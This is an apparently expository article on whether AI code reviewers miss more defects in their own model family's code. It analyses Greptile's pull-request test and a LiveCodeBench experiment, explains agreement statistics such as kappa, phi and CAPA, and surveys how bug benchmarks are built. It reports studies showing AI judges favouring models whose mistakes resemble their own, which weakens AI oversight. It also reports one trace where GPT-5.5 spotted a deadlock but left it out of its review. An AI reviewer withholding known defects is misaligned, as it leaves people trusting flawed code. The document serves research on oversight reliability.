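A large table doesn't help if the analysis still compares columns. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on mathematics, logic and general knowledge. They found that models that solve more problems are more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and from models in their own family, but slightly less likely to accept those from other families. This may be a real bias, but some of the pattern could come from difficulty. A strong model's own wrong answers tend to be on hard problems, where errors are harder to spot, and for each reviewer Lu and colleagues averaged over whichever authors fell into each group.

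Whether a gap exists can depend on the scale. Suppose reviewer P finds 95% of its own defects and 75% of Q's, and reviewer Q finds 60% of P's and 40% of its own. Both reviewers do 20 points worse on Q's code, so the gap in percentage points is zero. But the odds, meaning the number of defects found for each one missed, fall from 19 to 3 for P, a factor of more than six, and from 1.5 to 0.67 for Q, a factor of about two. The gap is −0.52 when calculated with the logarithm of the odds instead of recall, so on that scale the same-model pairs do better than the separate effects would predict.

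Percentage points suit a team that wants to know how many defects the reviewer will miss. Log-odds are often better for testing whether two models share a weakness, because recall can't exceed 100% and differences in percentage points shrink as it nears that limit. When all four recalls are near 50%, the two scales nearly always agree.

Recall also can't distinguish a reviewer that fails to recognize its own model's faults from one that accepts its own model's code more readily, whether sound or faulty. Telling them apart requires a second table showing how often each reviewer rejects each author's sound changes. This table matters most when reviewers are poor at telling good code from bad. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) asked coding models to accept or reject finished implementations without telling them who had written the code, and the verdicts were right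 only 53% of the time. When reviewers are that close to guessing, a difference in recall between two pairs may mean only that one reviewer rejects more code.

### Greptile's test on real pull requests

Caridad (2026), in *Models are worse at reviewing their own code*, measured miss rates for all four pairings of author and reviewer, using defects from real pull requests. Caridad works at Greptile, a company that sells an AI code reviewer. Caridad used 500 pull requests by Claude Code and 500 by Codex, identified by traces such as a line crediting Claude or a title beginning "[codex]". Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each reviewed every pull request three times, using the review commands built into Claude Code and Codex.

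To build a list of known bugs, Caridad collected about 1,500 comments and used people's reactions, votes and the later history of the code to confirm that the problems were real. A language model then decided whether a reviewer's comment matched a bug on the list, which can introduce errors. The results include only high-severity bugs.

Recall averaged 61.0% for the two cross-model pairs (60.0% and 62.0%) and 52.1% for the two same-model pairs (53.7% and 50.5%), a gap of 8.9 points. Same-model review therefore missed 47.9% of the bugs and cross-model review 39.0%, so models missed about 23% more bugs when reviewing their own code. The result is the same in log-odds, with the odds of finding a bug about 1.4 times as high in cross-model review. Recall was lower for both same-model pairs than for either cross-model pair, which could not happen if recall depended only on how hard each author's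 bugs were to find and how good each reviewer was.

Caridad's explanation is that each model tends to introduce the kinds of bugs it also tends to miss. The article gives the mix of bugs in each author's code and each reviewer's recall for each kind.

| Kind of bug | Share of bugs in Claude's code | Share of bugs in Codex's code | Recall, Opus 4.7 | Recall, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing behavior | 35.1% | 24.2% | 63.3% | 69.0% |
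| Semantic intent | 21.4% | 27.4% | 40.4% | 33.9% |
| Error handling | 18.4% | 22.6% | 59.4% | 55.2% |
| Security | 9.4% | 6.7% | 68.4% | 72.4% |
| Performance | 5.0% | 7.5% | 57.1% | 51.1% |
| Contract and schema | 4.7% | 5.2% | 46.6% | 50.2% |
| UI behavior | 4.3% | 3.6% | 57.9% | 59.3% |
| Build breakage | 1.7% | 2.8% | 58.8% | 82.4% |

In six of the eight categories, the model whose code has the larger share of that kind of bug is also worse at finding it. The exceptions are contract and schema bugs and build breakage, which are more common in Codex's code but which GPT-5.5 finds more often than Opus does. The pattern holds only when comparing the two models with each other. Missing behavior is the most common kind of bug in Claude's code, yet Opus finds it more often than most other kinds.

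The pattern is also far too weak to explain the gap. If each reviewer's recall on a category were the same whoever wrote the code, we could predict all four cells by weighting the reviewer's recall on each category by that category's share of the author's bugs. This predicts a gap of about 0.6 points, while the measured gap is 8.9. Nearly all of the gap must therefore come from differences within the categories, such as Opus finding Codex's error-handling bugs more easily than Claude's, or from the way Caridad ran the test.

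Random variation in which bugs were listed is unlikely to explain the gap, although Caridad gives no confidence intervals and doesn't say how many of the bugs were high-severity. If only 500 were, the gap would have a standard error of about three points, assuming the bugs are independent. There are more serious doubts about the test itself.

One is the list of known bugs, which can't include a bug that nobody commented on. The article doesn't say who wrote the comments, but Greptile's own reviewer usually runs on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. If a GPT model wrote most of the comments on Claude's code, the list for that code would be mostly bugs that GPT models can find, which would give GPT-5.5 an advantage there.

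The instructions may also have affected the gap in miss rates. GPT-5.5 initially posted one or two comments per review, compared with seven or eight for Opus, and its recall was very low. Caridad told it to aim for seven to ten comments and kept adjusting the wording until its recall improved. If the new instructions helped equally with both authors' code, the gap in percentage points would be unaffected, but the article doesn't report whether they did. It also doesn't report false alarms for each pair.

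Some of the missed bugs may be ones the model identified but did not report, because OpenAI's built-in review prompt requests only those problems the author would want to fix. In one trace, GPT-5.5 correctly identified a deadlock, where two operations each wait for the other to finish, but left it out of its review. With the extra instructions from the tuning, it reported the same bug.

The two sets of pull requests also came from different tasks. If developers use Codex more for a kind of software that Opus happens to review well, a gap would appear even without any shared weakness. Some pull requests may also be attributed to the wrong author. Caridad accepted branch names beginning "codex/" as evidence of authorship, whereas Selvanayagam and Ghaleb refused to rely on branch names alone because users can choose them. That rule was the main reason they set aside 38% of their 4.6 million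 candidate pull requests. A Codex label also identifies the product but not the model version, so some "same-model" reviews may have paired an older OpenAI model with GPT-5.5. These labeling errors would probably make the gap look smaller than it is.

Finally, Greptile had a commercial interest in the result. The day after the article appeared, Greptile (2026) released Model Inversion, an experimental feature that detects which agent wrote a pull request and sends it to a different model for review. This doesn't justify dismissing the figures, but an independent repeat of the test would be useful.

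### Xiang and colleagues' test on contest problems

Xiang and colleagues tested the same two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 (which they call Codex), in the experiment where the reviewer reads a draft and writes the final program without running any code. They used 116 medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest tasks with hidden tests. The six conditions were each model working alone, each reviewing its own drafts, and each reviewing the other's. Both authors attempted the same problems and both reviewers saw the same drafts, which removes one of the main doubts about Caridad's comparison.

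| Author | Reviewer | Failing drafts repaired | Working drafts broken | Final programs that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | none | | | 106 of 116 (91.4%) |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 106 of 116 (91.4%) |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 96 of 116 (82.8%) |
| Codex | none | | | 83 of 116 (71.6%) |
| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 98 of 116 (84.5%) |
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 104 of 116 (89.7%) |

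They advise having Claude review Codex's drafts, but not the reverse. Both reviewers significantly raised the pass rate of Codex's drafts. Codex lowered the pass rate of Claude's drafts, though only just significantly (adjusted p = 0.046), and Claude's review of its own drafts made no difference overall.

This is useful advice about these two models, but it doesn't show whether it matters that the author and reviewer are the same model. Claude was the better author. It was also at least as good as Codex at repairing either model's drafts, and it broke fewer working ones. That alone would favor using Claude as the reviewer. Xiang and colleagues found no significant difference between the two cross-model pairs, but that comparison is about which model reviews which. None of the paper's comparisons tests the same-model gap.

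The sign of the gap calculated from their counts depends on the outcome. For final programs that pass, the same-model average is 87.9%, which is 1.7 points higher than the cross-model average of 86.2%. For repairs of failing drafts, the cross-model average is 54.4% (the mean of 26 in 33 and 3 in 10) and the same-model average is 46.8%. This 7.6-point gap in favor of cross-model review is close to Caridad's 8.9.

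The two results differ because cross-model reviewers broke more working drafts, 9.1% on average compared with 5.0% for same-model reviewers. There were 189 working drafts and 43 failing ones, so a small difference in how often reviewers broke working drafts outweighed a larger difference in how often they repaired failing ones. In total, cross-model reviewers repaired 29 drafts and broke 18, while same-model reviewers repaired 24 and broke nine. Thirteen of the 18 were Claude drafts that Codex broke.

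Averaging the four cells with equal weight cancels out differences in reviewer skill. Pooling the repairs instead gives 29 of 43 across models and 24 of 43 within them, a difference of 11.6 points. That difference includes part of Claude's general advantage at repairing drafts, because most of the failing drafts are Codex's, which gives Claude more weight as a cross-model reviewer and Codex more weight as a same-model one.

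The 7.6 points are still weak evidence. They come entirely from the five additional Codex drafts that Claude repaired, since the two reviewers did equally well on Claude's own failures. Claude had only ten failures, so if it had repaired one more of them, the gap would have shrunk by five points, and two more would have reversed it. The study also kept only problems where all six conditions produced a valid program, which may have removed some of the hardest cases.

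### Repairing a program and detecting its defect

A repair rate doesn't measure recall, even with many drafts, because a reviewer may correctly spot a fault and then fail to write a working replacement. In a code review where the author makes the changes, that reviewer would have done its job, but Xiang and colleagues count it as a failure.

A reviewer can also repair a program without noticing what was wrong with it. One of Claude's 26 repairs of Codex drafts only removed formatting marks that had kept the test system from reading the program. A reviewer could also ignore the draft and solve the problem from scratch. Claude passed 104 of the 116 problems when reviewing Codex's drafts and 106 when working alone, so its pass rate as a reviewer is close to what it would be if it had discarded every draft. However, the examples that Xiang and colleagues inspected suggest that Claude usually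 kept the draft's structure and fixed one part.

Second attempts can also succeed by luck. Codex repaired 21 of its own 33 failures, but it may have found the mistakes or may just have had another chance at problems it can solve some of the time. Adding a condition in which each model writes a second program without seeing the first would show how many successes to expect from trying again.

The damage to working programs also depends on the task. The reviewer always had to produce a final program, so it could leave a draft unchanged only by copying it out. In one case, Codex replaced a correct method for finding medians with one that failed. In an ordinary review, it might instead have posted a mistaken comment, which the author could have ignored. But models also find fault with correct code in other setups. Jin and Chen found that models asked for a yes-or-no verdict often rejected correct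 functions, and did so more often when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix.

The right outcome to measure therefore depends on what the reviewer is allowed to do. If it edits the code and its version goes straight into the product, the final pass rate matters, and in this experiment the same-model pairs did slightly better. If it only comments or decides whether to approve, the relevant measures are how many defects in the author's code it reports and how often it objects to sound code. Xiang and colleagues saved the drafts and reviews, so someone could ask each model to list the faults in the 43 failing drafts before changing anything, and count how many real ones it names.

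## What correlation and agreement statistics show

Measuring a miss rate for every pairing of author and reviewer requires a separate set of confirmed defects for each author. Most research on dependence between models takes the much easier approach of giving two models the same items and summarizing how far their errors overlap, usually as a single number. Researchers choose among at least six such statistics, and the choice can make the same two models look closely linked or almost unrelated.

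### Six numbers from one table

Suppose reviewers A and B judge the same 100 changes, each containing one defect, so that missing the defect and approving the change are the same event.

| | B misses | B catches | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misses | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| A catches | 8 | 52 | 60 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

If their misses were unrelated, B would miss 20% of the 40 changes that A misses, which is 8. They share 12.

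*Raw agreement* is the share of changes that get the same verdict from both, here 12 + 52 = 64%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects this for chance. With these miss rates, unrelated reviewers would agree on 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 56% of the changes, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.64 - 0.56}{1 - 0.56} = 0.18$$

*Phi* is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no outcomes, and *Yule's Q* has the same numerator with a different denominator:

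$$\phi = \frac{12 \times 52 - 28 \times 8}{\sqrt{40 \times 60 \times 20 \times 80}} = 0.20 \qquad Q = \frac{12 \times 52 - 28 \times 8}{12 \times 52 + 28 \times 8} = 0.47$$

The *Jaccard overlap* is the number of shared misses divided by the number of changes that at least one reviewer missed, which is 12/48 = 0.25. The *observed-over-expected ratio* is 12/8 = 1.5.

The next table compares these values with those from two other cases that have the same miss rates. In one, the misses are unrelated, and in the other, A misses everything that B misses.

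| | Unrelated (8 shared) | Example (12 shared) | Most possible (20 shared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 56% | 64% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Phi | 0 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| Yule's Q | 0 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Jaccard overlap | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Observed over expected | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Raw agreement shows how often a second verdict would differ from the first, but it is high for any two good reviewers because they both catch most defects. Kappa measures how close two reviewers are to being interchangeable. Kappa and phi are identical when both reviewers miss the same number of defects, and neither can reach 1 otherwise. A phi of 0.61 would be a moderate correlation for two equally good reviewers, but it is the maximum possible for A and B because their miss rates differ.

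Yule's Q doesn't have this ceiling, but it equals 1 whenever all of one reviewer's misses are among the other's, which is a worse problem. If A missed 90 of 100 changes and B missed only two, both of which A also missed, Q would be 1, although chance alone would produce 1.8 shared misses on average. The Jaccard index isn't corrected for chance, so it depends mostly on the miss rates. If two reviewers' misses are independent, their expected Jaccard index is about 0.67 when each misses 80 of 100 changes and about 0.05 when each misses 10.

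The observed-over-expected ratio is the easiest for a team to use. If the ratio is 1.5 and B misses 20% of all defects, B would also miss 30% of the defects A misses. But the ratio can't exceed one divided by the larger miss rate, so ratios from rare failures and common ones aren't comparable. Ron and colleagues found 429 shared failures against 115 expected, a ratio of 3.7. Two code reviewers that each miss half of all defects can't have a ratio above 2, even if they miss exactly the same ones.

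*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) provides a real example, in which GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two responses was better. On one dataset, the judges were wrong about 8% of the time, the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. On a second dataset, about safety, they were wrong 29% of the time and the correlation was 0.60, which implies a ratio of only about 2.5. The ratio is lower even though, when one judge erred, another was more likely to err too (roughly 72% of the time, against 62% on the first dataset).

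### When there are few errors to count

All six numbers except raw agreement become unstable when errors are rare. Suppose two better reviewers each miss only two of the 100 changes. If they share one miss, phi and kappa are both 0.49, Q is 0.98, and the observed-over-expected ratio is 25. If they share none, phi and kappa are both −0.02, Q is −1, and the ratio is zero, while raw agreement only falls from 98% to 96%.

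Even with many more errors, 100 items give phi a standard error of about 0.1, so a correlation of 0.20 is barely distinguishable from zero and cannot be distinguished from 0.30. *Beyond accuracy*, discussed below, introduced a kappa-type measure for comparing image classifiers with people, and *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) later put confidence intervals around its values. The gap between people and classifiers was probably real, but the measure was too noisy to distinguish the classifiers from one another.

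Some papers report how many standard deviations the overlap is above chance, as Nogueira and colleagues do for pairs of programs. Their score equals phi times the square root of one less than the number of tests. For A and B it is 0.20 × √99, or about 2.0. With ten tests the score can't exceed 3, while with a million tests a phi of 0.01 gives a score of 10. The score measures how confident we can be that some dependence exists, and a large value may reflect a large test set more than a strong link.

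### Agreement on verdicts and agreement on errors

Every change considered so far has been faulty, so two reviewers that give the same verdict are either both right or both wrong. When some changes are sound, kappa calculated over all verdicts can be badly misleading.

Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 faulty changes and 100 sound ones, and each is wrong on 10% of each kind, with unrelated errors. They agree on 82% of the changes. Each rejects half of the changes overall, so the agreement expected by chance is 50%, and kappa is 0.64. Kappa is this high because both reviewers are usually right, not because their errors are related. Both accept only one of the 100 faulty changes, which is the number expected if their errors are independent.

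Now suppose that both reviewers miss the same 20 faulty changes, and that each rejects 40 sound changes that the other accepts. They agree on 60% of the changes, compared with 52% expected by chance, so kappa is only 0.17, even though the second reviewer catches none of the faulty changes that the first one missed.

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) deals with the first problem by applying kappa to whether each answer is right or wrong instead of to the answer itself, a measure it calls *error consistency*. If the two models have accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, the expected agreement is $p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$. Error consistency is the observed agreement in excess of this, divided by the largest possible excess. For the first pair it is zero, as it should be. For the second pair it is 0.05, even lower than the ordinary kappa, because the false rejections, which never coincide,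 offset the misses, which always do. For code review, the calculation has to be restricted to faulty changes.

### Measures made for language models

Many tests of language models consist of multiple-choice questions, which offer several ways to be wrong. Error consistency counts two models as agreeing if both are wrong, even if they chose different answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a replacement called CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement. It has the same form as kappa:

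$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities, averaged over the questions. For each question, that chance is found by multiplying the two models' probabilities for each option and adding up the products. The expected agreement assumes that each model always gives the right option its average probability for right options and splits the rest evenly among the wrong ones.

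For example, two models answer 100 four-option questions with complete confidence. Each gets 30 wrong, including 15 that both get wrong. Their error consistency is 0.29 whichever wrong answers they chose. CAPA is 0.17 if they chose the same wrong answer on five of those 15 questions, and 0.38 if they did so on all 15.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to study nine AI judges, which graded other models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and this held for every judge after controlling for the graded model's accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). The largest Qwen model in the study marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% to 41%).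 This is close to the problem in code review, where a reviewer approves faulty code because it would have made a similar mistake.

They also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reached the same conclusion with a simpler measure, which was how often two models gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong. Across 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong options at random. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

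Kim and colleagues then used a regression to see which pairs matched most often. Sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to the match rate on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture, which they could check only for the Hugging Face models, added 7.6. Accuracy mattered at least as much. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13.5 points more often than two average ones. If both models are among the best available, choosing a reviewer from another company may therefore reduce shared errors less than one might hope.

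Some of this agreement may come from the questions. Many have one especially tempting wrong option, and strong models mainly miss the questions where that option is very tempting. A mistake in the answer key would have a similar effect, since two models that both gave the true answer would be counted as making the same error. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for tempting options across 38 models and ten benchmarks. Their measure is essentially a Jaccard overlap that counts only identical wrong answers. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question coincide. The overlap beyond that estimate averaged about 0.14, where the maximum is 1. This correction also removes any mistake that nearly all models make. That makes sense when looking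 for a special link between two models, but such a mistake would still get through a code review.

### A missed bug has no "wrong answer"

These improvements don't carry over to code review. A reviewer can miss a defect only by not reporting it. If two reviewers approve the same faulty change, they have given the same wrong verdict, so Kim and colleagues' measure would always be 100%. Goel and colleagues prove that CAPA is the same as error consistency when there are only two possible answers and CAPA doesn't use probabilities.

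The author makes a specific mistake, but a reviewer's approval doesn't show whether the reviewer made the same one. Suppose an author misreads a requirement and sorts a list in the wrong order. A reviewer that approves the code might have misread the requirement in the same way, or it might never have checked the order.

Matching wrong answers do become false approvals when a judge answers each question itself and approves only the answers that match its own. If such a judge gets half of the author's failed questions wrong and its wrong answers match the author's 60% of the time, it approves 30% of the author's wrong answers. Kim and colleagues also simulated judges of this kind and found that they overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, and did so most for models from their own developer or family.

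A code reviewer could check a program by predicting what it should output for a given input and comparing this with what it does output. When a reviewer has approved faulty code, researchers could ask it for the correct output on an input where the code fails. If it gave the same wrong output as the code, that would suggest the reviewer and the author share a misunderstanding, while the right output would suggest the reviewer overlooked the fault.

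### Two reviewers of the same faulty code

Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, measured dependence between reviewers on faulty code only. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the two reviewers' false approval rates. The chance that both approve a faulty change is then

$$P(\text{both approve} \mid \text{faulty}) = f_1 f_2 + D$$

where D is the excess over independence. For A and B, this is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.04 = 0.12. Phi is D divided by $\sqrt{f_1(1-f_1)f_2(1-f_2)}$, so the same correlation adds more joint approvals when the false approval rates are near 50% than when they are small.

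Gao and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, repeatedly revise 30 short Python functions, producing 2,700 revisions. Three reviewers estimated the probability that each revision was acceptable: a fresh copy of the same model, the larger Qwen2.5-14B, and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B from another company. At the usual cutoff of 50%, DeepSeek accepted 99% of the revisions. To compare the reviewers more fairly, the researchers had each one approve the 70% it rated highest.

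They report the share of approved revisions that were wrong. About 30% of all revisions were wrong, so we can also use their figures to estimate the kind of error rates used for code review.

| Reviewer | Approved revisions that are wrong | Faulty revisions approved | Sound revisions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B (same model as the author) | 5.0% | 12% | 5% |
| Qwen 14B | 4.1% | 10% | 4% |
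| DeepSeek 6.7B | 24.0% | 56% | 24% |

The two Qwen reviewers' false approvals had a phi of 0.641. The two reviewers both approved the same 7% or so of faulty revisions, compared with about 1% if their errors had been independent. Qwen 14B and DeepSeek had a phi of 0.021. Someone choosing a reviewer by its low correlation with the others would pick DeepSeek, even though it approves more than half of this author's faulty code and the author's own model is a far better reviewer here.

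Low correlation is only valuable if the reviewer can also tell faulty code from sound code. Requiring approval from both Qwen 14B and DeepSeek would reduce the share of faulty revisions that get through from about 10% to 6%, slightly lower than with the two Qwens. However, any extra veto reduces that share. Rejecting 40% of changes at random would reduce it about as much, and the errors would be uncorrelated with Qwen 14B's, but it would also reject 40% of the sound code. DeepSeek does better than that, though it still rejects about a quarter of the sound revisions.

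The correlations also depend on the cutoff. When each reviewer approved 75% of the revisions instead of 70%, all three pairs showed dependence clearly above zero. This may be partly because only about 70% of the revisions were correct. At 75%, even a perfect reviewer would have to approve some faulty ones, and the reviewers may have found the same nearly correct revisions the most convincing. A phi measured at one cutoff doesn't necessarily apply at another.

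These figures are also imprecise. The 2,700 revisions come from only 30 tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for the Qwen pair's phi runs from 0.096 to 0.935. Many revisions were identical, and when Gao and colleagues counted each distinct program once, the share of approved programs that were wrong was 39% for Qwen 14B and 47% for DeepSeek, a much smaller difference. The models differ in capability as well as family, and all three are far weaker than current leading models.

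Hossain and colleagues found a similar pattern with stronger models, but on preference judgments rather than code. The errors of leading models had an average correlation of only 0.07 with those of small open models, which were right about two-thirds of the time. Adding five of these small models to a panel of six leading ones raised its majority-vote accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a majority vote of just GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%, even though their errors were strongly correlated.

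Phi is most useful for estimating how much information a panel of judges provides. If *k* judges have an average pairwise correlation of φ, the variance of their average error is the same as for a smaller number of independent judges:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\phi}$$

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their average phi was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. Kohli notes that the correlations may differ in code review, where a judge's output is more complex than a single label.

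### Where the author fits in

The statistics in the last part compare two reviewers. They can show whether a second reviewer would catch what the first one missed, but they don't include the author. Replacing one reviewer with the author doesn't work, because in a set of faulty changes the author has erred every time and its outcomes don't vary. Phi and Q are then undefined (zero divided by zero), kappa is always 0, and the observed-over-expected ratio is always 1, whether the reviewer misses 5% of the defects or 95%.

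Phi can be calculated once the sample includes the author's sound changes, but it then reflects whether the reviewer is wrong more often on faulty changes than on sound ones. In the first section's example, the reviewer wrongly approved 27 of 80 faulty changes (34%) and wrongly rejected 20 of 200 sound ones (10%), which gives a phi of 0.29 between the author's errors and the reviewer's. If the reviewer had also wrongly rejected 34% of the sound changes, phi would fall to zero, but the reviewer would still have approved 27 faulty changes.

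The observed-over-expected ratio does work if its baseline comes from defects the author didn't produce. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the author's own defects by its miss rate on defects planted independently of that author. In the earlier example with routine and hard code, the reviewer missed 53% of the author's defects and 40% of defects spread evenly over the work, a ratio of 1.33. When the pair also shared misunderstandings, the reviewer missed 70% of the author's defects, a ratio of 1.75. Ghanem describes how to measure this ratio but doesn't report any measurements. A ratio above 1 may only mean that the planted defects were easier to find, and a reviewer with a ratio of 1 can still miss many defects.

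The conditional miss rate is therefore the direct measure of how much of this author's faulty work the reviewer will let through. Ghanem's ratio adds a valid comparison with other defects if the two sets are equally hard. Phi and joint false approval rates help in deciding whether to add a second reviewer. CAPA, error consistency and matching wrong answers are calculated from models' separate attempts at the same tasks. They can suggest which pairs are likely to share blind spots and are worth testing first.

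## Which defects to test on: mutants, planted bugs and the author's own mistakes

To measure a miss rate, researchers need code with known faults. They can change correct code by a fixed rule, have a person or a model plant a bug, use old bugs that developers fixed, or collect programs that an author model got wrong. The choice can change a reviewer's miss rate several-fold, and it determines whether the result applies to a particular author.

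### How mutation works

The function below charges a library borrower a daily rate for a late book, up to a maximum of 20.

```python
def late_fee(days, rate):
    fee = days * rate
    if fee > 20:
        fee = 20
    return fee
```

A mutation tool applies rules such as "replace one arithmetic operator with another" or "add one to a constant". Each time it applies a rule, it saves a copy of the program with that single change, called a mutant. It then runs the project's tests on every mutant.

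| Version | 3 days at 2 (should be 6) | 10 days at 5 (should be 20) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 20 | passes |
| `days * rate` becomes `days + rate` | 5 | 15 | fails both tests |
| `fee > 20` becomes `fee > 21` | 6 | 20 | passes |
| `fee > 20` becomes `fee >= 20` | 6 | 20 | passes |

A test "kills" a mutant by failing on it. Here the tests kill the first mutant, and the other two survive. The second is a real fault, because it charges 21 for seven days at a rate of 3, but neither test covers a case like that. The third always gives the same result as the original code, because a fee of exactly 20 stays at 20 either way. It is an equivalent mutant, and a reviewer that approves it has made no mistake.

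Researchers have to remove equivalent mutants before they score a reviewer, but no algorithm can identify all of them, as Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*. Many researchers therefore keep only the mutants that fail at least one test. In *Challenging Bug Prediction and Repair Models with Synthetic Bugs* (2023), two mutation tools produced 1,908,566 mutants. Of these, 699,575 were syntactically correct, and tests confirmed 434,215 of those as bugs. The other 265,360 syntactically correct mutants were a mixture of harmless changes and real faults that the tests didn't catch.

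### Why evidence about tests doesn't settle the matter

DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward introduced mutation in 1978 to judge tests. The method assumes that programmers write nearly correct code, so real faults are small departures from a correct program. It also assumes that tests which catch small faults will catch larger ones.

The best-known check of these assumptions is *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, by Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), which used 357 real faults from five Java programs. Test suites that killed more mutants also tended to detect more real faults, even after controlling for code coverage. About 73% of the real faults were linked to mutants made by common rules, meaning that tests exposing the fault also killed those mutants.

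Mutants match individual bugs much less closely. Wang and colleagues had language models write mutants for 1,991 real Java bugs. They scored each mutant from 0 to 1 by how much the tests it failed overlapped with those its real bug failed. Their best method averaged 0.38, compared with 0.26 for an earlier one.

All of this evidence is about tests, which respond only to what a program does. A reviewer that reads code also responds to how the code looks. Suppose the library gives borrowers the first day free, and an author model leaves this rule out of the function above. A suitable test would catch the omission as easily as it would catch `fee > 21`. But a reader can spot `fee > 21` without knowing the library's rules, because the next line sets the fee to 20 and the two numbers don't match. The missing rule leaves five lines with nothing odd in them, so the reviewer has to compare the code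 with the requirement to notice the omission.

In Caridad's data from real pull requests, "missing behavior" and "semantic intent" bugs together made up more than half of those in Claude's code, and more than half in Codex's. A mutation rule that swaps operators is poorly suited to producing either kind.

### Bugs from a project's history

Version-control histories contain many real bugs along with their fixes. The simplest way to reuse a bug is to reverse its fix. But the reviewer then sees a change that nobody would submit, such as one that deletes a safety check for no apparent reason. Some code review benchmarks instead trace each bug to the pull request that introduced it.

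Pereira and colleagues started from SWE-Bench, a collection of bug reports and fixes from open-source Python projects. For each fix, they looked up which earlier commit had last changed the same lines and which pull request that commit came from. They kept a bug only if this search found exactly one pull request. They also had Claude Opus 4.5 discard bugs that it judged impossible to infer from the code. These steps reduced 2,294 bugs to 584, and their tests use a more carefully checked subset of 174. The Claude filter makes the test fairer, since some bugs depend on facts that no reviewer could know. But it also removes any bug that Claude wrongly considers undetectable, which could inflate a Claude reviewer's score.

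Tracing a bug to the change that caused it is error-prone because the last commit to touch a faulty line may only have reformatted it. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) traced 1,168 bugs to the changes that seemed to have caused them. They had Claude Opus 4.8 check the results, and it rejected 37%. Their final benchmark, CRBugBench, has 1,800 review tasks. They inspected 40 of its bugs by hand and found that 37 were valid.

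The best agent in that study, running Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs in open-source projects within its top five comments. This is about twice Pereira and colleagues' best result, but the two studies used different models, bugs and scoring rules. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on private code from a large company. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the drop to bugs that require more knowledge of the project. Models may also have done better on the public projects because their training data included the code and its later fixes.

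A more common approach, according to Yang and colleagues, uses human reviewers' comments as the answer key. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) does this for 350 pull requests. In *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), Zheng, Wang and colleagues extracted defects from human review threads for 2,269 tasks. They had a language model label each task three times, kept only tasks where all three runs agreed, and had developers check the results. They also removed pull requests that later turned out to have introduced a bug. Removing these makes the answer key more complete, but it also excludes changes whose defects escaped review, and every defect in the key is still one that a human reviewer noticed.

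Bugs that were later fixed are a selective sample too. *PROBE* (2026) compared bugs that coding agents found with bugs that maintainers fixed. Maintainers more often fixed failures visible when running the program, or behavior that contradicted its description. Agents more often found logical errors that made results subtly wrong. About 85% of the agents' findings were valid, but at the maintainers' current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid ones would remain unfixed for at least a decade. A benchmark built from past fixes would contain few of these bugs, so it would be a poor measure of how often a reviewer misses them.

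A historical bug is also not evidence about a particular AI author's mistakes unless that model wrote the change. The open-source changes in CRBugBench date from 2015 to 2026, so people presumably wrote most of them.

### Bugs that people or models plant

Bugs planted by hand can be more varied than bugs generated by a rule. In an early example, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to find faults in ChatGPT's code. They paid contractors to edit subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and to describe each one as if they had found it in a review. They also used natural bugs, which an earlier contractor had spotted in ChatGPT's unedited answers.

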